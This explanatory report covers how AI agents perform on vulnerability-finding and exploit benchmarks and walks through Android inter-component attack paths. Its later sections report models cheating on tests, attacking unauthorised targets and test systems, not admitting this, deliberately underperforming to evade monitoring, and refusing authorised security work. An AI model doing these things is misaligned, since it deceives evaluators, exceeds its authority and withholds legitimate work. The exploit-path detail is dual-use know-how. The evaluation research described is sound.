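An agent with internet access may be able to skip the search. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents had web access, and some downloaded the official fix or a published input that triggers the bug. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel tasks in those runs, and 106 (the figure in the table) when the researchers repeated the tests offline. They had also changed the grading by then, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of web access alone.

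CyberGym-E2E comes closer to a real search, because the agent must find a flaw, trigger it and then write a patch. It has 920 flaws from 139 projects. Shi, Rheem and colleagues report that agents were good at patching but had much more trouble finding and triggering the flaws, which lowered their overall scores. The developers' fix typically changed seven lines in one file, while the median project has 1,811 files. Once an agent knows which lines to change, the size of the project has little effect on the remaining work.

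Models can find unknown flaws, but the yield is low. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without telling it what to look for. It caused 56 crashes, which the researchers traced to 22 previously unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven.

### Following a flaw from one project into another

Most applications include code from other projects, and a flaw in that code does not always affect the application. Automatic scanners usually compare only names and version numbers, so they raise many false alarms. Someone then has to check whether the application uses the faulty function, and whether an attacker could exploit the way it does. This requires following data and control through both codebases.

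VEX-Bench tests whether agents can judge if a known flaw in a dependency is exploitable in the application that uses it. It has 75 cases from 35 real projects written in Java, Go and Python. The agent gets the application's code and the flaw's public identifier. It must look up the flaw, decide whether the application is affected and, if not, choose one of four reasons, such as that the application never reaches the faulty code. It doesn't have to trigger the flaw. Security experts decided the correct answers.

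The benchmark's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of affected applications that the model catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score, at 81.6%, and GPT-5.5 was close behind at 79.9%, but they made different mistakes. Of the 75 applications, 22 were affected. In an average run, GPT-5.5 missed six of these and raised two false alarms, while Opus 4.6 missed about three and raised six false alarms. A developer who wants to miss as few flaws as possible would probably prefer Opus 4.6, despite having more false alarms to check.

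Both models gave the right verdict in almost 90% of cases overall, but even a program that always answered "not affected" would be right in 71%.

Giving the right reason was harder. GPT-5.5 chose the right category of reason in 78% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 76%. The average F1 score across categories, which counts rare reasons as much as common ones, was 73.5% for GPT-5.5, 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 61.1% for Opus 4.6. Models therefore sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, which suggests that they had not fully followed the code.

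The experts didn't always agree either. All five independently labelled the same 15 cases, and their agreement was good but far from complete. Later reviewers confirmed only 88% of the labels without changes. Some of the models' apparent errors may be cases on which experts could reasonably disagree.

These agents didn't read whole projects either. Opus 4.6 processed about 297,000 tokens per case, counting repeats, which is roughly a ninth of the tokens in the median project. It cost about $0.60 per case, and GPT-5.5 cost $1.08. The experts needed around half an hour per case.

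### Where long runs break down

Even an agent that can locate and follow the relevant code may run out of time or lose track of what it was doing. In SEC-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 reached the 90-minute limit in 208 of its 344 runs. When it did finish, it succeeded on 61% of the V8 flaws, 58% of the SpiderMonkey flaws and 91% of the kernel flaws, higher than GPT-5.5's rates on all three.

More time would probably have raised Opus 4.6's score, but not to those levels. Models finish easy tasks sooner, so the completed runs are likely to contain more of them. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from having six hours per task. The weaker open-weight models in SEC-bench Pro, by contrast, hit the time limit in fewer than 5% of their runs and mostly stopped early without a result. The weaker models in ExploitBench similarly stalled before using all their turns.

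Failed runs also used more tokens than successful ones, and more than twice as many for GPT-5.5. Lee, Liu and colleagues note that this fits 2025 research in which models performed worse once their input grew beyond a certain length. But task difficulty could easily explain the pattern instead, because a hard task takes longer and is more likely to end in failure even if a long record of the run does no harm. Separating the two explanations would require giving a model the same task with a longer and a shorter record.

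*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) showed how easy it is to misread such failures. In the main experiment, an agent explored a small simulated computer network. It had to find a particular value, complete two, eight or 20 other steps, and then use the value. An agent that failed would seem to have forgotten the value.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, mainly because it had trouble finding the value rather than remembering it. Many of its failures came before it had ever seen the value, and when it did find the value, it usually completed the task. To test a possible cause, the researchers sent the agent a hint explaining which services used which protocol in one set of runs, and an uninformative message of the same length in matching runs. The agent found the value in 95.4% of the runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% of the others.

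When the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect. Finding the value also no longer reliably predicted success, because many more failures came later in the task. A fix for one model's failures may therefore be useless or harmful for its successor.

This study is weak evidence of how often the best models fail, because the networks were artificial, the Flash models are not Google's strongest, and the longest version of the task had only 20 steps between finding the value and using it. But it shows that researchers can't tell from a failed run alone whether the agent forgot a fact, never found it or couldn't use it. The same is true of failures on large codebases, including those that led people to blame size in 2024.

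### Which difficulties still limit the best models

Context window size no longer seems to be a serious limit. GPT-5.5 triggered 77% of the kernel flaws in SEC-bench Pro, even though no current window could hold the Linux kernel. When searching for unknown flaws, a larger codebase mainly makes the search more expensive. Carlini and colleagues split their search into thousands of separate runs so no single run had to cover all the code.

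For the strongest models, building, running and keeping track of the work now also depends largely on time and money, as GPT-6 Astra's 41-hour attack on a browser suggests. Weaker models still stop early or run out of time. Using a second model can help. On SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 together triggered 55 flaws, nine more than GPT-5.5 alone.

It is less clear whether the best models use very long inputs well. None of the security tests described here varied the length of the input while keeping the task the same. Agents can often avoid long inputs by reading only what they need, but difficulty with long inputs could still matter in runs that last for days, when an agent has to rely on summaries of its earlier work.

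Finding the relevant code is easy when someone has described the flaw, at least in projects the size of those in CyberGym. Without a description, finding the code is still a limit, though spending more on the search usually uncovers more flaws.

Following data and control flow across files is probably the most important remaining difficulty, because reading more code does not solve it. This difficulty best explains why GPT-5.5 did worse on JavaScript engines than on the much larger kernel, and why models in VEX-Bench gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. GPT-6 Astra's results on V8 suggest that newer models have improved at this too.

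## Why Android inter-component communication is difficult

In 2024, Lee and colleagues also named inter-component communication as a weak point of language models. Android apps use it to send messages between their own parts and to other apps. Following data between files is already hard in a large codebase, and it is harder in an Android app because the link between two pieces of code may depend on a settings file, another app, or a selection the phone makes only when the app runs.

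### How Android apps pass messages

Android apps are built from four types of component. An activity is a screen that the user sees. A service works in the background, for example by uploading a file. A broadcast receiver waits for announcements, such as a low-battery warning. A content provider stores data, such as a list of contacts, and supplies it on request.

Activities, services and broadcast receivers communicate through messages called intents. An intent can carry an action (what the sender wants done, such as displaying a picture), categories that give more detail about how to do it, and extra data as named values. An explicit intent names the component that should receive it. An implicit intent only describes the task, and Android looks for a component that has declared it can do that task. A chat app can therefore open a link in a browser that its developers didn't know about.

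Every app also has a manifest, a configuration file that lists its components and the permissions other apps need to use them. The manifest marks some components as exported, which means they accept messages from other apps. Exporting a component is often necessary, since a photo app can't receive shared pictures without it. But a malicious app on the same phone can send messages to an exported component too. Android stops the malicious app from opening another app's private files directly. If an exported component handles its input carelessly, though, the malicious app may be able to make that component open the files for it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack.

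### A path that no single file shows

Imagine a photo app with an import screen, which accepts pictures from other apps, and a background service that saves them. The data takes this route:

another app → import screen → saving service → file in the photo app's private storage

The other app sends an intent containing a picture and an album name. The import screen displays the picture, then sends the picture and album name to the saving service in a second intent. The service uses the album name to decide where to write the file. If no component checks the name, a malicious app may be able to send a name that makes the service overwrite a private file, such as the photo app's settings.

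| File | What it contains | Why it looks safe by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The import screen is exported and the saving service is not | An app must export something to receive shared pictures |
| Import screen's code | The screen passes the album name on | The name is only text, and the screen writes no files |
| Saving service's code | The service writes a file to a place based on the name | Only the app's own components can call the service |

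The flaw exists only in the combination of the import screen and the service. Reading the code of either one alone is not enough to find it, because a reader needs to know both that the import screen passes on text from strangers and what the service does with that text.

Memory defences such as address randomisation don't stop an attack on a flaw like this, and the exploit may be a short app that sends one message. Lee and colleagues point out that formatting such a message correctly takes real engineering work, but the attacker must first know the path and the conditions along it.

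### What hides the path

A traditional program starts in one place, while an Android app can start from any of its components. The Contacts app is a large example with 54 entry points, but the Samsung apps that Lee and colleagues analysed on Android 12 had 26 on average. Few of them are useful to an attacker. In Samsung's ServiceMode app, permissions block an attacker from using all but two of the 30 entry points. Anyone searching for a flaw therefore has to rule out many harmless routes.

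The receiver of a message may also be unknown until the app runs. Android chooses the receiver of an implicit intent partly based on which apps the user has installed. An app can also register broadcast receivers while running, and these don't appear in the manifest. PathSentinel, the tool Lee and colleagues built, ignored them for this reason.

Many developers add another layer of their own. In *DEEPEXPLOITOR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined 20 popular apps and found that nine used a router, a table of short labels and their matching screens that the app fills in as it runs. If the photo app used a router, the import screen's code would contain only a short label instead of the saving service's name.

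Permissions also complicate matters, because the rule that protects a component is separate from its code. Each permission has a protection level. Android grants a "normal" permission to any app that requests it, but reserves a "signature" permission for trusted apps, such as those from the phone's manufacturer. One app may require a permission whose protection level is set in another app's manifest. In Samsung's telephony app, Lee and colleagues found a flaw behind a signature permission. Several preinstalled apps, including Samsung's browser, held that permission, but someone examining only the telephony app could not have known this and might have thought other apps couldn't reach the flaw.

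Attackers often have no source code either. They work from the APK, the compiled package that users install, and use a decompiler to turn it back into approximate source code. Developers often obfuscate their apps by replacing descriptive names with meaningless ones, and sometimes the decompiler fails. Lee and colleagues got a OnePlus app called GameInstaller to open an installation file of their choice, but couldn't tell whether it would install the file, because the decompiler had failed on the relevant code.

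Reading the code can't fully settle whether an attack works, so a tester has to install the app on a phone or an emulator (a simulated phone), put it in a realistic state, send the message and look for the effect. The effect might be a changed file, a new screen or a record on a remote server, so a single test like ExploitGym's check for a hidden secret won't detect every breach.

### LetterBomb

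These obstacles affect conventional tools as well as language models, but researchers had automated some exploits of this kind by 2017, when Garcia, Hammad and colleagues presented LetterBomb in *Automatic Generation of Inter-Component Communication Exploits for Android Applications*. LetterBomb used no language model. The paper uses the Carnegie Mellon group's definition of an exploit, with an intent as the input.

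LetterBomb starts from a statement in the app that looks dangerous and works backwards, using symbolic execution to find what an intent must contain for the app to reach that statement. This keeps the number of paths manageable because the tool ignores those that lead elsewhere. It then adjusts the intent to suit the type of flaw and sends it to the app in an emulator. Logging code that the tool adds to the app or to Android records whether the attack worked.

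Garcia and colleagues ran LetterBomb on 10,000 apps from Google Play. It flagged 835 as vulnerable and produced 181 exploits. Of the exploits, 104 only crashed the app, which is closer to a triggering input than to a full exploit. Another 25 made an app load a web page the researchers chose. The other 52 opened parts of an app's interface that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach, such as a main screen that normally requires a login. All 52 came from three apps. The process took about three to four minutes per app for each type of flaw.

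LetterBomb shows that automatic exploit writing can handle the messages between components. Its main limitation is that it covers only three types of flaw, and the researchers had to work out in advance how to recognise, attack and check for each type. A language model might handle flaws that nobody has written rules for.

### What PathSentinel showed about language models

Lee and colleagues built PathSentinel, published in July 2024, to find flaws like the one in the photo app. They used conventional tools for almost all of the analysis. PathSentinel reads the manifests and permissions to find entry points an attacker could use. It traces data from those entry points to file operations and uses symbolic execution to calculate the input that would cause the breach. A language model, Google's Gemini, then writes a small test app that delivers this input. The researchers installed and ran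 the test apps themselves.

PathSentinel found 51 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 217 apps from Samsung and OnePlus phones, with two false alarms. The manufacturers had confirmed four of the 51 when the paper came out. These figures mainly measure the conventional analysis tools, since the language model wrote code only for flaws those tools had already found.

The paper explains this division of labour by saying that language models have trouble identifying flaws in inter-component communication, because doing so takes "a deep understanding of the application's structure and component interactions". It cites no source for this and doesn't test it directly, but it reports a small related experiment on whether Gemini could write the test app without PathSentinel's analysis.

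The experiment used 16 confirmed flaws. Seven involved only one component, and Gemini wrote a suitable test for each after receiving a description of the flaw, its location and the decompiled code. The other nine involved communication between components and code that the decompiler had only partly recovered. For these, Gemini produced one partly correct test. The researchers then added PathSentinel's results, including the right entry point, the order of the components and the structure of the input. With this help, Gemini wrote usable tests for all nine, although some of the code it wrote for PathSentinel needed small corrections.

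The jump from one partial success to nine usable tests suggests that Gemini could write the code but couldn't work out the path. This supports the researchers' decision to combine the two kinds of tool, but it is weaker support for a general claim about language models. All nine difficult cases combined communication between components with missing code, so either could have caused the failures. The experiment used one model from 2024 and tested whether it could write code for flaws the researchers had already located, while the claim was about finding flaws. Lee and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and the sample limited.

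*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Android Application Vulnerability Analysis* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2024), from the same summer, tested nine models, including GPT-4, on 100 samples of vulnerable Android code. It couldn't settle the question because each sample was a fragment of an app, so the models never had to follow a message through a whole app.

### A2 and its small apps

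A year later, *Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) described A2, a system that uses language models for much more of the process. Models read an app's decompiled code and manifest and list suspected flaws, and conventional scanners can add to the list. Other models then try to demonstrate each flaw in an emulator, and a separate model decides from its own observations whether the attempt worked.

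The researchers first tested A2 on Ghera, a public collection of 60 apps, each written to contain a particular vulnerability. A2 found 47 of the 60 intended vulnerabilities and 28 other real ones, 75 in all. It then demonstrated 46 of the 75 (61%), or 51 (68%) when a stronger model did more of the work.

These percentages understate how often A2 succeeded in demonstrating the flaws it could test. It couldn't test 17 of the 75 flaws, mainly because it had no way to intercept network traffic, and two more were in apps that wouldn't install. It demonstrated 46 of the 56 flaws it tried, or 82%.

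Wang and Zhou also ran A2 on 169 real apps released in 2024 and 2025. A2 found 104 previously unknown vulnerabilities and demonstrated 57 of them (55%). Manual review showed that three other flaws A2 had marked as demonstrated were false alarms.

The paper lists its results by type of flaw, so we can compare flaws in inter-component communication with all the others. The two middle rows of the table count only the flaws that A2 tried to demonstrate.

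| Result | Communication flaws | All other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Intended Ghera flaws found | 12 of 17 | 35 of 43 |
| Ghera flaws demonstrated, cheaper models | 15 of 18 | 31 of 38 |
| Ghera flaws demonstrated, stronger model | 17 of 18 | 34 of 38 |
| Flaws in real apps demonstrated | 9 of 12 | 48 of 92 |

Once A2 had found a communication flaw, it was at least as likely to demonstrate it as any other kind. The last row shows that it demonstrated 75% of communication flaws and 52% of other flaws, but this gap is mostly due to network flaws. A2 demonstrated only one of the 23 network flaws it found in real apps, and without them the rate for other flaws rises to 68%.

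Communication flaws were slightly harder to find, with 71% found compared with 81% of other flaws, but 17 cases are too few to conclude much from this difference. The best of the three conventional scanners that Wang and Zhou tested found three of the 17 communication flaws, while OpenAI's o3 found 12 by itself.

Four of the five flaws that A2 missed depend on task affinity, a manifest setting that influences how Android groups screens from different apps together. An attacker can misuse it to put a fake screen where the user expects a real one. All four language models and all three scanners missed these four flaws. Wang and Zhou explain that the danger comes from how Android manages several apps at once, which can't be seen in any one app's code. This is good evidence that models in 2025 still could not find some communication flaws, though only for flaws of this type.

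The small size of the apps is a more serious reservation. An average Ghera app has about 46,000 lines of code, but A2 removes outside libraries before the models read anything. In the discovery stage, the models then read only about 1,300 to 1,550 tokens per app, or roughly 150 lines at ten tokens per line. A model can read such a small app all at once, so connecting two components is easier than in the Contacts app.

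The real apps were larger, averaging about 116,000 lines including libraries, but Wang and Zhou excluded any app over 5 MB because the models' context windows were limited. Many popular apps are far bigger. A2 demonstrated nine communication flaws in real apps, so models could handle some such flaws outside a teaching collection, but this doesn't show that the same method would work on an app with dozens of entry points and its own router.

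### Apps with their own routers

DeepExploitor uses much the same method as PathSentinel on larger apps. It looks for flaws that an attacker can exploit with a deep link, which is a link that opens a particular screen inside an app. Such a link is dangerous when it makes the app display the attacker's web page in a built-in browser window, where the page may be able to use functions that the app meant only for itself. To reach that window in an app with a router, the link must contain the right label and usually several other values in the right structure.

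Conventional analysis reconstructs the router's table and collects the conditions a link must satisfy. A language model then finds values that meet them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 402 popular apps that combine ordinary screens with web pages. The system built valid links to the browser window in 136 of them and complete exploits for 83, which the researchers confirmed by hand. In 41 apps, the flaw could expose private information such as phone numbers or login tokens.

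Some of these apps were easy targets, since 43 of the 83 didn't check at all which web pages they were loading. But the attacker still had to find a way through the app to the browser window. To measure how much each part of the system contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version of DeepExploitor | Apps exploited |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 83 |
| Without analysis of the router that selects screens | 46 |
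| Without recorded examples of the app's own function calls | 27 |
| Without analysis of the router that selects functions | 22 |

The choice of language model seemed to matter much less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried five models on a random sample of 30 apps and report that all five could produce working exploits, including one with only seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. So the difficult part was again working out where messages go, which this system did with conventional analysis.

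The conventional analysis also caused some of the failures. The researchers checked 50 of the apps that DeepExploitor hadn't exploited and found that seven were exploitable. One used a series of if-then conditions in place of a table, and another chose the code to run by a name computed at run time. The tool's fixed methods couldn't follow either. A language model that reads the code might have done better, since a programmer can easily understand a series of if-then conditions.

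### Can a model follow the messages by itself?

*Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers asked language models to do taint analysis, which means following private data, such as a phone's location, to see whether it reaches somewhere unsafe, such as a network connection. The models could look up functions in the decompiled app and see what called each one, but they received no map of the app's messages. The researchers compared the models with FlowDroid, a widely used conventional tool that PathSentinel is partly built on.

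The test was DroidBench, a public set of 190 small cases with known answers. On the cases that involve inter-component communication, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.95, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.97, and FlowDroid scored 0.17. Gemini's advantage over FlowDroid was among its largest on these cases. Over the whole benchmark, Gemini scored 0.96 and FlowDroid 0.55.

This result is the opposite of what the 2024 claim suggests, but the comparison is less striking than it looks for three reasons. The researchers ran FlowDroid with its default settings, although other researchers have built an extension, IccTA, to handle this kind of communication. DroidBench has been public for years, so its cases and answers may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also left out the cases in which data passes between two apps, because neither approach supported them, yet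 an attack by a malicious app always involves a second app.

Miazzo and colleagues also tested five real apps. Gemini reported 17 data flows that FlowDroid had missed, and manual inspection confirmed 16 of them, but Gemini also missed several that FlowDroid had found. These results show that the model's ability isn't confined to DroidBench, but five apps are too few to establish how complete its results are on a large app. A flow of private data to a log file may be a leak, but the models only had to find such flows, not exploit them.

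### Attacks by a malicious app

There is very little direct evidence on whether current models can exploit Android's inter-component messages without help. The main exploit benchmarks, including ExploitGym, leave out Android apps. The best exception is *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark built from 13 open-source Android apps in active use, some with more than ten million downloads.

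In one part of the test, the agent must write a malicious app that attacks the target from the same phone, through intents, exported components, content providers and similar channels. The malicious app has only the privileges of an ordinary installed app. By default, the agent gets only the target's obfuscated APK and a running copy to experiment with. It has two hours and may submit one exploit, which the evaluators then run on a fresh emulator.

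The researchers wrote 495 checks, most of them specific to one app, to decide whether an attack had worked. Each tests a security rule (for example, one user can't read another's files) rather than a particular flaw, so it can detect an attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw. General checks, such as whether the app had crashed or leaked a planted secret, never detected a successful attack.

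One of the apps was Home Assistant, which controls devices in the home. It reports the phone's location to a server, which can be set to unlock the front door when the owner arrives. An agent found that the app accepted location updates from any other app on the phone, a previously unreported flaw that let a malicious app make the owner appear to be at home. As in the photo app, the danger comes from a chain of steps, since the receiver only accepts a location and a rule on the server then unlocks the door.

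Each agent had two attempts at each of the 13 apps. The table shows how many apps each agent broke into when acting as a malicious app with only the target's APK.

| Model | Apps successfully attacked |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 of 13 (15%) |

These agents had to find the flaw, work out how to reach it and write the exploit without a map from a tool like PathSentinel. It is therefore no longer true in general that language models can't deal with communication between Android components. When the same agents attacked from outside the phone, using an ordinary account on the app's server, each succeeded against only two of 12 apps. The two kinds of attack involve different flaws, but the messages on the phone were not the harder target here.

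Access to the source code raised the success rate only from 29% to 33% across all agents and both kinds of attack. Decompiled and obfuscated code therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than it was for Gemini in 2024. But all 13 apps are open-source, and the models may have seen their code in training, which would make access to the source less useful. An app whose code has never been public could be harder to attack.

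The scores are also imprecise. Seven successes in 13 apps are compatible with a true success rate of about 25% to 81%, even if the apps were a random sample, and the top three models' scores differ by only one app. The Claude models might have scored higher if they had refused less often. Opus 5 refused to continue in 46% of the runs where the attacker was a malicious app and the model had only the APK, although the researchers had special permission from Anthropic for security work. Some apps may also have no usable flaw, so the highest possible score may be below 13.

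Most importantly for the 2024 claim, the score combines several kinds of attack, including attacks through shared storage and built-in browser windows, which may involve few or no messages. It also doesn't separate flaws that a single message can reach from those that require data to pass through several components. A model could score well by finding exported components that lack a permission check, which is much easier than tracing a path like the one in the photo app. A benchmark that varied only the number of components along the path would be a far better test.

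### Flaws in the phone's own software

MobileCybench didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Mythos models. The nearest result for GPT-6 Astra is from FrontierCyber, where it found a previously unknown flaw on a modern, up-to-date mobile device. According to Irregular, an app with permission to read text messages, but not to change or delete them, could use the flaw to do either. The model found the flaw by reverse-engineering the relevant parts of the phone's system. It tried the method on data belonging to its own apps before using it on the target message.

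This is a failure of the boundary between an app and a system component, the kind that Android's permissions are supposed to protect. It suggests a current model can understand a permission rule well enough to notice where a real phone fails to enforce it. But it is a single case, and Irregular doesn't name the operating system or give technical details, because phones in use may still have the flaw.

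Researchers have better evidence about Android's kernel. In *Aftershock*, published in November, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave agents public fixes for the Linux kernel and asked them to attack Android versions that didn't have those fixes yet. (Qian also co-wrote PathSentinel.) The attack had to start from an ordinary app, which can use much less of the kernel than a normal Linux program, and Android's production mitigations were on. Unlike in ExploitGym, the agents weren't given an input that triggered the flaw.

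Of 152 candidate flaws, the agents triggered 38 from inside an app and turned 17 into exploits that gave the app full control of the system. The successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. When the researchers adapted some of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

Android's restrictions on apps therefore don't stop publicly available models from attacking the system underneath. But these exploits corrupt the kernel's memory and don't involve intents or exported components. A model could be very good at writing them and still miss the flaw in the photo app, where every line of code does what its author intended.

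## What an exploit benchmark score can and cannot show

GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, 42% on ExploitGym and 38% on Irregular's FrontierCyber when OpenAI released it in September 2026. These scores differ mostly because the tests differ. Each score measures the model's performance on one set of tasks under one set of conditions, but most readers want to know something broader, such as what an attacker could do with the model. A score can overstate this if the model remembered an answer or found a way around the task, and understate it if the model refused to try or the testers stopped it early. Both kinds of error can affect the same score.

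### Remembered answers

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes a benchmark's answers, inflating the model's score. Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities are especially prone to it because AI companies collect training data from the public web, which contains the patches, technical discussions and sometimes complete exploits.

OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and described one suspicious run. The model received the description and patch for a V8 flaw but couldn't produce a working exploit. It then ran code by exploiting a different V8 flaw that it had learned about in training. That flaw was still present because the benchmark uses old versions of V8.

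OpenAI doesn't say whether the run earned credit. If it did, the verifier accepts exploits for the wrong flaw, which is the gap that Cheng and colleagues' account implied.

How much memorization matters depends on how the score is used. Many attackers target machines that have missed years of updates, and a model that remembers old exploits would help them. But memorization makes the score misleading as evidence of whether a model can exploit flaws that nobody has published yet. There is also no sharp line between remembering an answer and having learned a technique from published examples, as human experts do.

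### GPT-6 Astra on newer flaws

GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on V8 flaws from June to August 2026. That score depends less on memorization, because the model's training data ended before anyone disclosed those flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.5% on the same flaws, though it had scored 78.5% on the original benchmark.

OpenAI changed much more than the age of the flaws, so the drop from 100% to 39% cannot be attributed to contamination alone.

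| | Original ExploitBench, as OpenAI ran it | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 older V8 flaws | 20 recent, high-severity V8 flaws |
| Target | V8 by itself | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| Credit | Share of 16 capabilities, with full credit for running code | Running code only |
| Attempts | Results of five attempts combined | Probably an average over attempts |
| Highest possible score | 100% | Unknown, perhaps below 100% |

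Partial credit doesn't affect GPT-6 Astra's perfect score. A model gets full credit for a flaw only if it runs code, so an average of 100% means that Astra ran code in at least one attempt at every task. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% may include many flaws for which it gained primitives and got no further.

The last column says "probably" because the scoring method is inferred from the score. A score of 39% on 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws, so it can't be a simple count of the flaws the model exploited. An average over repeated attempts would explain the fraction. If so, every failed attempt lowered the new score, whereas the original test counted a flaw as exploited if the model succeeded at least once in five tries.

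OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and says the model scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The higher score reduces GPT-6 Astra's lead from about seven times to a little over three.

The new test is still good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can exploit flaws it has never read about. The two unreported flaws it discovered during the test also support this. To measure contamination itself, researchers would need to compare old and new flaws of similar difficulty, using the same targets and scoring for both.

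### When the model exploits a different flaw

Models often succeed through a flaw other than the intended one, and memory is only one of the reasons. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets in ExploitGym, 69 of them this way. Wang and colleagues read records of such attempts and found two patterns. In the more common one, the agent was studying the flaw it had been given when it noticed a nearby one that was easier to exploit. In the other, it decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and looked for another by reading the source code or, occasionally, by fuzzing.

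These 69 captures can reasonably be treated as measurement errors because they don't show how serious the intended flaw is. Wang and colleagues also point out that some captures could rely on flaws in old software that the agents had memorized. Counting such captures also changes the comparison between models. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 tasks to 16. Claude Opus 4.6 captured twice as many secrets as Gemini 3.1 Pro (36 to 18) but exploited the intended flaw only slightly more often (15 to 12).

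But an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. An agent that gives up on one flaw, then finds and exploits another in the same program, has arguably done something harder than the task. On this view, 25% (226 of 898) is a better measure of Mythos Preview's ability to break into these programs than 17%.

Both counts are useful, and a benchmark should publish both. They would be easier to interpret if testers also reported how many of the alternative flaws were already public, because a published flaw mainly threatens outdated software, while a new one also threatens up-to-date software.

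### Cheating

Models sometimes break the rules of a test. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its cyber tests, in which agents search for a secret hidden in a simulated system. The study defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is forbidden or outside the scope of the task. All five models studied, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that were not the target, including those running the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

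More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more. AISI searched the run records for cheating with a language model, which can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable because they did not always admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, although some may have misunderstood the rules.

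These figures count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating inflates published scores. AISI's staff also read the records of the runs behind its published results and know of no successful cheating in them. A tester who checks only whether the model returned the secret could miss cheating. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes the wider point that a pass rate doesn't show how a model achieved its results.

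Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that, in the same month, OpenAI's models got internet access during an ExploitGym run and looked for information about the benchmark. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

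That result is encouraging, but it may not hold in other situations. In late September AISI announced that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that other software depends on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Finding no cheating in one test is therefore a poor reason to stop checking for it in the next.

### Refusals and weak elicitation

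A model can also score low because it refuses the task or because a safety filter blocks it. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters on. The filters blocked the model before it used any tool in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. With the filters off, the same model solved 120 tasks. The filtered result describes the product as OpenAI deployed it, so the model's ability has to be judged from the unfiltered one.

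With the filters switched off, a model may still refuse tasks because of its training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, too few to make much difference. Refusals mattered far more for Claude Opus 5 in MobileCybench.

Other models accept the task but stop too soon, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in ExploitGym. Testers can try to prevent this by writing better instructions, supplying specialised tools or reminding the model to keep going. Such efforts to draw out a model's full ability are called elicitation. A method that helps one model can hurt another, as the reminders in ExploitBench did, so giving every model the same instructions is not necessarily fair.

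Wang and colleagues gave all the agents the same main instructions, but Mythos Preview also had a file of additional guidance. They provided no tools made specifically for exploit writing. They acknowledge that instructions suited to each model, or better tools, might have raised the scores. An attacker with a particular target could spend weeks on such improvements.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. That result makes a low score less reassuring, especially if the model has reason to expect consequences from a high one. It doesn't show that Astra held back in its cyber tests, where it set records.

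A faulty grader can lower a model's score even when the model solves the task correctly. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably trace a crash to the source files responsible, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added a second agent to investigate the cause of each crash and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers. GPT-6 Astra then scored 85.4% on the May version of the benchmark, which covers 183 flaws in JavaScript engines.

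### Limits on time and computing

A model's score depends partly on how much time it is given. In ExploitGym's main runs, GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Some of those attempts would have succeeded with more time.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising compute limits changes both how capable agents appear and how fast the best models appear to improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* says the study covered seven benchmarks and that success rates rose by up to 25%, with notable gains in cybersecurity. Newer models benefited most, so a limit that was ample for models a year ago may hide much of the progress since then. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, also concludes that testers need large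 token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

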